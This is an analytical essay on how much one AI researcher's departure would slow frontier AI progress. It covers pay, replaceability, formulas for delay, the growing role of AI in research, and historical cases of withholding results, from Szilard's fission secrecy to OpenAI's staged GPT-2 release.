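High pay is the most visible evidence that some AI researchers are hard to replace. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with other labs by recruiting their staff. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making large offers. A Meta spokesperson denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

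Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he earned the largest bonuses and Meta's shares did extremely well. He refused, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and in September 2026 told colleagues that he was leaving.

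Google made an even larger deal in 2024, paying $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* reports that a key motive was to bring back Shazeer, the company's co-founder, who had helped invent the transformer while at Google. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* notes that the deal also brought in his co-founder and part of their research team, so the price covered more than Shazeer's return. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week.

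Employees other than these stars are also highly paid. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare* reports that OpenAI's share grants in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 employees. At Anthropic, visa filings for 2026 list base salaries for technical staff from about $134,000 to $1.38 million, according to Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*. Such a wide range under one job title suggests that some of these people are much harder to replace than others.

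In China, an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A headhunter quoted there thinks only about 200 people in the country can lead a large pretraining run, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. They learned to do it at the few companies with enough compute to let anyone practise. Others can't get that experience quickly, so higher pay must do very little to increase the supply for at least a year or two.

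A researcher's pay can be far higher than what the field would lose without her, partly because labs' budgets are so large. If she can save 1% more of a $10 billion compute bill than the runner-up could, she is worth an extra $100 million to the lab, although she is only slightly better at the job.

Rivalry between labs raises the price of a researcher further. Suppose she adds two more units of progress than her replacement would. If one lab hires her from another, it gains two units and its rival loses two, so the gap between them changes by four. A lab that cares mainly about its position relative to its rival may be willing to pay for all four. The field as a whole gains nothing from the move, and would lose only two units if she left AI. 宁明亮Seerning similarly argues that companies base their bids on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person.

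A company may also be paying for what a recruit knows about a competitor's methods. Researchers in China call this knowledge the "recipe", which covers a model's size, the mixture of its training data, and the tricks that worked or failed. When Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, his arrival quickly improved ByteDance's work on image and video models, according to 华尔街见闻. Alibaba lost a researcher, but his former colleagues presumably still knew much of the recipe. If he had left AI instead, ByteDance would have had to find that knowledge another way. For the spread of such knowledge, the job a researcher takes next can therefore matter more than the one she leaves.

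Much of the hiring moves people between companies. 宁明亮Seerning cites one count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Barret Zoph went from OpenAI to Google in August 2026, two months after Shazeer made the opposite move.

Pay is therefore good evidence that labs find certain researchers hard to replace quickly, but weak evidence of how much AI would slow down without them. A high salary also doesn't directly show the elasticity of supply, which depends on how many more people seek these jobs when salaries rise. If high pay persuades enough students to enter the field, *r* will fall over time, and a post that nobody could fill in 2026 may have several good applicants in 2030. Inferring a high *r* from pay alone would be circular, but I think pay and the scarcity of experience together make it plausible for the few hundred people who lead major projects. For a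 new graduate competing with many others, something closer to the first column of the table seems more likely.

### When cautious people stay away

The person who takes the job may differ from the one who turned it down in both skill and concern about AI's risks. If cautious people decline jobs at frontier labs, less cautious people may take them.

In a hypothetical field made up of one lab of 1,000 people, 300 are cautious. Half of the cautious ones leave, and only 10% of the people available to replace them are cautious.

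| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements hired | 120 | 30 |
| Staff afterwards | 970 | 880 |
| Cautious staff afterwards | 162 | 153 |
| Cautious share, previously 30% | 17% | 17% |

The lab becomes much less cautious in both cases, but its staff shrinks by 12% when replacements are scarce and by only 3% when they are plentiful. Leaving therefore reduces the lab's caution by a similar amount either way, while the benefit of slowing the lab down depends on *r*. The example assumes that few of the available replacements are cautious. If half were, the share of cautious staff would still fall, to 22% when replacements are plentiful and to 19% when they are scarce.

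Labs may make the problem worse by the way they attract replacements. In the supply and demand model, newcomers arrive because pay has risen, so they are people who can be persuaded by money. One departure raises pay too little to matter, but years of rising pay could change who applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share this concern. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in August that Amodei was worried about employees joining for the wrong reasons, and that the company asked candidates bluntly about money. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* links the worry to Anthropic's rapid growth and rapidly rising valuation. His worry suggests that high pay can affect who joins, but not that cautious people's refusals caused the change.

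A refusal can also influence the employer being refused. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Amodei asks new recruits to tell rival companies why they turned them down. After this has happened five times, he says, "the other company gets really sick of it". Amodei has an obvious interest in recruiting this way. But when candidates keep telling a lab that they declined because of its safety record, the lab has a reason to improve it that unexplained refusals would not provide.

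### Working for change from inside

The argument for staying is that a cautious employee can do more than keep a less cautious person out of the job. She may have access to models, compute and colleagues that outsiders lack, and she can influence what those colleagues consider normal. Miles Brundage made this case in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, where he wrote that people could do particularly valuable work at OpenAI on safety and security, or on capabilities if they used their influence to make the company safer.

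Some people go further and defend taking capabilities jobs, which aim to make models more powerful. In the comments on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one person argued that another engineer would do such work about as well, but with less concern for safety. The commenter added that managers can easily dismiss warnings from a safety specialist, whose job is to worry, but would find it harder to dismiss them from an engineer who builds the models.

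This argument for staying works only if the employee is easy to replace as an engineer but hard to replace as a cautious colleague. That is possible because skill and caution are different. But an engineer who is easy to replace has little bargaining power, since the lab would lose almost nothing if she left. A leading researcher has more power, but her work probably speeds the lab up more. For her, staying is worthwhile only if her influence on safety outweighs that contribution, which she can't dismiss by saying that someone else would have made it.

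Ellen doubts the influence would last. Managers can move a safety researcher to other work, and working long hours with people who have the same employer and pay can change what the researcher thinks is reasonable. A visible safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. On this view, a careful employee may do harm by making the lab look more responsible than it is, even if her research is good.

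Safety research can also make models more powerful or useful. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, played a major role in advancing capabilities over the past decade. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, because it made chatbots easier to control and easier to sell. A researcher who takes a safety job at a lab may therefore still speed up the lab's progress.

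The record at OpenAI gives some support to the sceptics. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its compute to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team reportedly never received it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune (2024) lists eight more researchers who left in the following months. If two senior people backed by a public promise could not secure the resources, a junior employee should not expect to do better. But the case does not show what OpenAI would have done without the team. Amodei, who had left OpenAI several years earlier, has called arguing endlessly with someone else's vision "incredibly unproductive".

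The best evidence that employees can influence AI development from within comes from company policy. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated in 2024) takes this as a sign that one lab can influence others. Employees wrote those policies, so some employees probably influenced companies other than their own, although outside pressure for safeguards was growing at the same time.

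80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI labs that aim directly at reducing risk, and advises readers to avoid most others unless they have great confidence in the lab's leaders. It says that wanting to change a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a major reason for joining, and warns that high pay makes it hard to leave. Its critics think that recommending any of these jobs improves the labs' reputations. The organisation discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

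In 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge for safety staff who stay at the labs. They would refuse to work on capabilities, take on a safety project only if they judged it beneficial overall, and keep in touch with people outside the labs who could challenge their reasoning. Gao had followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI. He thought the average safety project at a lab probably did more harm than good, though some were worthwhile.

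Some critics of the pledge thought it too strict, because many useful safety methods also improve capabilities. Others thought it too weak and said that safety staff should resign. Opponents of resignation replied that it would slow the labs only slightly and leave behind people who cared less about the danger. But they compared a cautious employee only with her replacement and left out the value of what she could do after resigning, such as investigating the labs, campaigning against them or advising governments.

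## How much one researcher changes the speed of progress

A rough formula turns the work that a field loses when someone leaves into a delay:

delay ≈ *T* × β × *s* × *r*

*T* is the length of the period, and *s* is the person's share of the field's human research labour. *r* is the part of that share that nobody replaces, which depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. β is the percentage by which progress slows when human research labour falls by 1%.

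When someone leaves, the field's labour falls by *s* × *r*, so progress slows by β × *s* × *r*. After *T* years, the field is β × *s* × *r* × *T* years behind where it would have been. The table shows two invented cases over five years, with β = 0.5.

| | One of 3,000 equal researchers | Someone who does 1% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the labour (*s*) | 0.033% | 1% |
| Part not replaced (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
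| Progress slows by | 0.0033% | 0.4% |
| Delay after five years | About an hour and a half | About a week |

The formula applies to the whole field and assumes that the researcher leaves AI altogether rather than joining a rival lab. It also assumes that progress is steady, that everyone contributes a little, and that the gap she leaves stays the same size for five years. That last assumption favors a high estimate of her influence. If the field gradually trained people to do her work, so that *r* fell evenly from 0.8 to zero, the effect would shrink from a week to less than four days.

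### How much of the work one person does

Scientists differ widely in how many papers they publish. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². In a field of 10,000 authors, about 6,100 would then have one paper each. The most prolific author would have about 78, which is 26 times the average but only 0.26% of all the papers.

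Paper counts are a poor measure of importance, and researchers' contributions may be more uneven than Lotka's counts. On the forum LessWrong, Coelho suggested that about 10,000 researchers might follow an 80/20 rule, with a fifth of them doing four fifths of the work. If the same pattern (a Pareto distribution) held all the way to the top, the top 100 people would do 53% of the work and the top person 28%. Such concentration is hard to believe in any field with thousands of capable people. A share of 1% for a leading researcher lies between these extremes, but nobody outside the labs has the data to check it.

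Counting only a researcher's own work also leaves out what she adds to other people's. Economists have measured this contribution by studying scientists who died early, because such deaths usually have nothing to do with how well a field is doing. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who had lived. The bereaved co-authors published 5% to 8% less, after adjusting for quality, and the drop lasted. It depended more on how close their research topics had been to the star's than on whether they had worked nearby. If a star had thirty co-authors and each lost 6% of their output, the total loss would equal the work of 1.8 people, not counting the star's own.

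*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. After the death, former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Other scientists published 8% more on average, which made up for the collaborators' lost papers within five years. Many of them were new to the subfield, and the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still working.

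The 2010 result suggests that a leading researcher's *s* is larger than her own output implies, and the 2019 result suggests that *r* falls over time, perhaps to zero. Both results may apply imperfectly to AI. Outsiders in biology could apply for grants, but outsiders to frontier AI need compute that only a few companies own. On the other hand, a lab can quickly reassign a departed star's compute to a junior colleague. In the life sciences, the subfields that the newcomers left may also have lost what the star's subfield gained.

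### A few large advances or many small ones

An average share means little if a few discoveries account for most of the progress. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000.

To find out where this gain came from, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have made the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient because the gains overlapped.

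The missing gains seem to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained larger networks, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. They extended the trend and estimated that, at 2023 compute levels, switching to an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind worked out in 2022 cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gain that the team could explain, including 72% from the transformer alone.

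These percentages depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The team could also explain only 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold gain. The rest may come from better training data or from many small improvements they did not test.

The large advances since then have also come in clusters. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, found that three of four measures of ability began to accelerate in the months when labs started using more reinforcement learning, letting models reason at length and spending more compute on each answer. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

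The best evidence that progress comes from many small advances is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, an average gain of a little over 4% a step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's working time. Contestants said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

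The contest's results are compatible with those of the experiments, because NanoGPT was a transformer from the start and a contest with a small model can't reveal a method that helps only at large scale. Rare changes of design seem to account for most of the total progress at the frontier, while small improvements add steady progress between them.

The average effect of a researcher on the speed of progress is misleading when applied to one person. Suppose 3,000 researchers make one great discovery in five years, and the field would have waited two more years for it without the person who found it. Shared among all of them, the two years come to almost six hours each, but the whole two years came from one person's work. Someone deciding whether to take a research job can't know whether she will make such a discovery, so the average is still the right number for her decision. A researcher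 with a record of important discoveries has reason to use a higher number.

The transformer greatly improved efficiency, but its eight inventors may have sped up progress by less than that improvement suggests, because others might soon have found it or something as good.

### Whether researchers or compute set the pace

β depends on how much of AI's progress comes from research at all. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives Epoch's estimate that better algorithms have been worth another threefold a year. In logarithms, algorithms therefore contribute about 44% of the combined growth:

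ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.1) ≈ 0.44

If having 1% fewer researchers slowed algorithmic progress by 1% and didn't affect the growth of compute, β would be 0.44. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding people to a project usually brings diminishing returns. If having 1% fewer researchers slowed algorithmic progress by only 0.5%, β would be 0.22.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to lower the estimate further. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries is one discovery becoming more valuable as companies buy more chips. But these figures mostly leave out training after pretraining, the source of much recent progress, so they may understate what researchers contribute.

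*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether compute can substitute for researchers by studying OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. If that ratio barely changes, they are complements, meaning labs need them in roughly fixed proportions.

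Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily researchers and compute can replace each other depends on how they measure compute. When they used the raw amount, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and values above 1 mean the two are substitutes. But an experiment on a frontier model needs more compute every year, because the models keep growing. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a lab could run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means researchers and experiments are almost perfect complements.

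Neither figure is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio that came from a report on OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

If researchers and compute are substitutes, a lab can make up for much of the loss of a researcher by buying more chips. If they are complements, the effect of the loss depends on which is scarcer. A lab with more ideas than it has chips to test loses almost nothing when one researcher leaves, while a lab with idle chips loses that person's full contribution. Labs in 2026 report a shortage of compute much more often than a surplus, which suggests that β is fairly low if researchers and compute are complements.

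A β of 0.5 therefore looks like the upper part of a plausible range, and 0.2 is at least as easy to defend. With a field of 10,000 researchers, the delays over five years become:

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher, *r* = 0.2 | 11 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average researcher, *r* = 0.8 | 42 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Lotka's most prolific author (0.26% of the work), *r* = 0.8 | 18 hours | 2 days |
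| Someone who does 1% of the work, *r* = 0.8 | 3 days | 7 days |

The uncertainty about *s* matters most, because a leading researcher's share may be a hundred times the average, while plausible values of β differ by a factor of two or three and those of *r* by a factor of four.

### How many departures would halve the pace

Coelho also asked other forum members how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. Coelho asked them to assume that someone who knew all the researchers could pick the most important ones, and that the labs could hire replacements immediately. One person, who said they had no inside knowledge, estimated between 25 and 1,000.

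The simple formula works only for small losses, but a related one covers large losses by assuming that the pace is proportional to human research labour raised to the power β. With β = 0.5, halving the pace would require losing three quarters of the labour, because the researchers who remain would each have more compute. The table assumes 10,000 researchers whose contributions follow the 80/20 rule, with the most productive leaving first.

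| | Nobody is replaced (*r* = 1) | A fifth of the lost work is replaced (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | About 70 people | About 340 people |
| β = 0.5 | About 1,260 people | About 6,300 people |
| β = 0.2 | About 7,950 people | Impossible, even if everyone left |

The guess of 25 to 1,000 is therefore most plausible if human labour is nearly all that matters, or if the best people are even further ahead of the rest than the 80/20 rule implies. The table probably understates the effect in the first year, because it leaves out the confusion of losing everyone who understood the largest training runs at once. It also relies on the same distribution that gives one person 28% of the work, so its smallest numbers are the least reliable.

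### When AI does part of the research

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train later ones, could change every input except *T*. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

If Claude had simply taken over 26% of what people used to do, the weight of human labour would fall by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.37. The hour and a half in the first example would become 65 minutes, and the week would become just over five days. But someone who hands a task to Claude can spend the time on something else, and whoever chose the task still influenced what Claude did.

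METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI has sped up a lab. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted.

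Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If both estimates are right, about 40% of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 depended on AI's help with research.

AI's effect on one researcher's influence depends on how people use it. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used it as an assistant. If an assistant doubles everyone's output, each person's share of the work stays the same, so one person's departure delays progress by the same number of days as before. But twice as much progress now happens each day, so a week's delay holds back work that would previously have taken two weeks.

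Individual gains can be much larger than the gain for the whole company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. But if the true individual gain is even a third of the staff's estimate, something else must be limiting the company's progress, such as the supply of compute or the tasks that AI can't yet do.

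### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models after pretraining, a measure of how badly each one predicted samples of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

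OpenAI, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, attributed the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), similarly suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once.

Loss also misses much of the progress in AI. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. A sevenfold change in the slope therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole was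 improving seven times as fast.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the figures are evidence that human research still mattered a great deal in 2026 and that it can take years to show results. Someone who left pretraining research in 2024 might have caused no visible delay until 2026, so a lab that looks unharmed a few months after a departure may still be slowed by it later.

### Fewer hands or more leverage

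One view is that human researchers will matter less as AI does more of their work. A lab that loses an engineer can run more copies of a model instead, which lowers both *r* and β. Another view is that each remaining researcher will matter more, because she directs more and more machine labour. Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction and a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The average member of such a firm would account for 1% of its work.

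*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model in which both views are right at different times. AI can do a fraction α of the tasks in research, and people have to do the rest. If AI labour is unlimited, the most research that *L* people can support is

*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ, a number below 1, measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. The next table applies *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) to an invented field of 1,000 people with these values.

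| AI labour, in human equivalents | Total research capacity, in human equivalents | Capacity lost if 1% of the people leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 90,000 | About 53,000 | 0.5% |
| 900,000 | About 92,000 | 0.9% |

At first, AI labour works like extra staff, so each person becomes a smaller part of a larger workforce. Once AI is doing all the tasks it can, adding more helps only a little, and the pace of research is limited by the people who do the remaining tenth. Losing one of them then reduces research capacity by almost the same proportion as it did before there was any AI labour, but that capacity is about ninety times as large.

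The model leaves out the compute that experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and for training as possible bottlenecks alongside human labour. If either kind of compute is the limit, more AI labour or a few more people would not speed up progress much. α is also unlikely to stay fixed, since better models will take over tasks that only people can do now.

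Nobody has measured where the labs are on this curve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in their everyday research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Both claims imply that a substantial part of the work still needs people, and those people probably have more influence on the pace than they had in 2024.

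The human part of research is also shrinking. In one of Anthropic's internal experiments, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate against the human rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is the sort of judgement that would make the remaining researchers valuable, so any increase in their influence could be brief.

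If AI could eventually do every task, the limit in the formula would disappear, and losing one more person would have no effect. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems build their successors and only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, a researcher's resignation would affect the date only if she had a say in how the lab used its compute.

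## How choices about publication and design change the direction

A researcher whose resignation would delay AI by only an hour may still influence what kind of AI people build. She may control a result that others need and can't quickly get for themselves, or she may choose between designs before so many people depend on one that switching becomes difficult. The formula for delay leaves out both kinds of influence because they come from her position, not from how much work she does.

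### A secret that two groups could have kept

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep research on chain reactions secret well before anyone knew how to produce one. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed sharing dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought secrecy was alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

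The discovery of fission raised the possibility of a chain reaction. If each uranium atom that splits releases more than one neutron on average, those neutrons can split further atoms. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed. Two days later Enrico Fermi, who worked alongside Szilard at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

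Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

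Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team feared that if others published first, it would lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group already had their result. Weart sums up their answer in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* as "Everybody is going to know it pretty soon anyway."

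That was a small-scale version of the inevitability claim, and the French helped to make it true. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. Others would surely have measured the number soon, perhaps within months, but with war so close even a few months might have mattered.

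### What the graphite measurement was worth

Szilard had more success the following year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw their work, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

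Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee controlled their publication across the United States without government help. Szilard had recognised that withholding papers would hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and had suggested paying them compensation.

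Weart argues that publishing Fermi's carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists concluded from their own measurement in January 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the usual account, Walther Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have exposed.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Bothe did overestimate the absorption of pure carbon, giving 7.5 millibarns where they give about 3.2. Millibarns measure the size of the target that a nucleus presents to neutrons. But Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical, because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The table gives their corrected values, with all impurities expressed as the amount of boron that would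 have the same effect.

| Material | Boron equivalent (parts per million) | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from an unusually pure coke (Speer) | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Purified graphite in the first reactor (AGOT) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 0 | 3.2 |

Bothe had burned some of the graphite and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed so he could subtract the effect of impurities. Neither he nor the Americans understood that much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. Fermi's low figure of 1940 was probably a lucky error, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

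German physicists learned about the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle measured it a few months after Bothe's experiment, and the German army acknowledged it in its review of February 1942 but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, heated it to higher temperatures and had the highest wartime priority for their orders. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

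Park and colleagues have the stronger case, because they explain what Germany could have done with the information. Withholding a result has the most effect when a rival lacks only that knowledge. Fermi's figure might have made Bothe suspect impurities sooner, but Germany would still have lacked the coke.

### What the silence gave away

Experts can also infer that something important is going on when publication on a topic suddenly stops. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an officer in World War II, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that the West was secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge the Soviet Union to build its own.

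Spies probably influenced the Soviet bomb project more than the silence in publications did. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a secret British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and nothing happened until further intelligence arrived, including some about German work. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

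Holloway also gives an example of a publication that did help a rival. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls published a method for calculating how much material a bomb needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms. However, the German invasion halted most of their work in June 1941, so the paper probably did little to speed up the Soviet bomb.

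The most lasting result of Szilard's campaign may have been a system of secrecy. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) records Wellerstein's view that the campaign had modest success at the time but led to the first serious system for reviewing physics papers for security. Government officials and then the army took over the system. The scientists who started it expected it to be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

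### GPT-2 and the end of open publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news articles, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to deceive others. It released larger versions over nine months, from one with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full 1.5 billion in November.

Others caught up well before then. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling also reproduced the largest version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted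 another group's published code and built their own collection of web pages because OpenAI had not released its data.

OpenAI had withheld the finished GPT-2 model but published a description of how it worked, so anyone with enough compute could make another, whereas Szilard had tried to withhold the finding itself. The delay still influenced other developers somewhat, since the company Hugging Face and a group in Seattle also chose not to release their largest models. But Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

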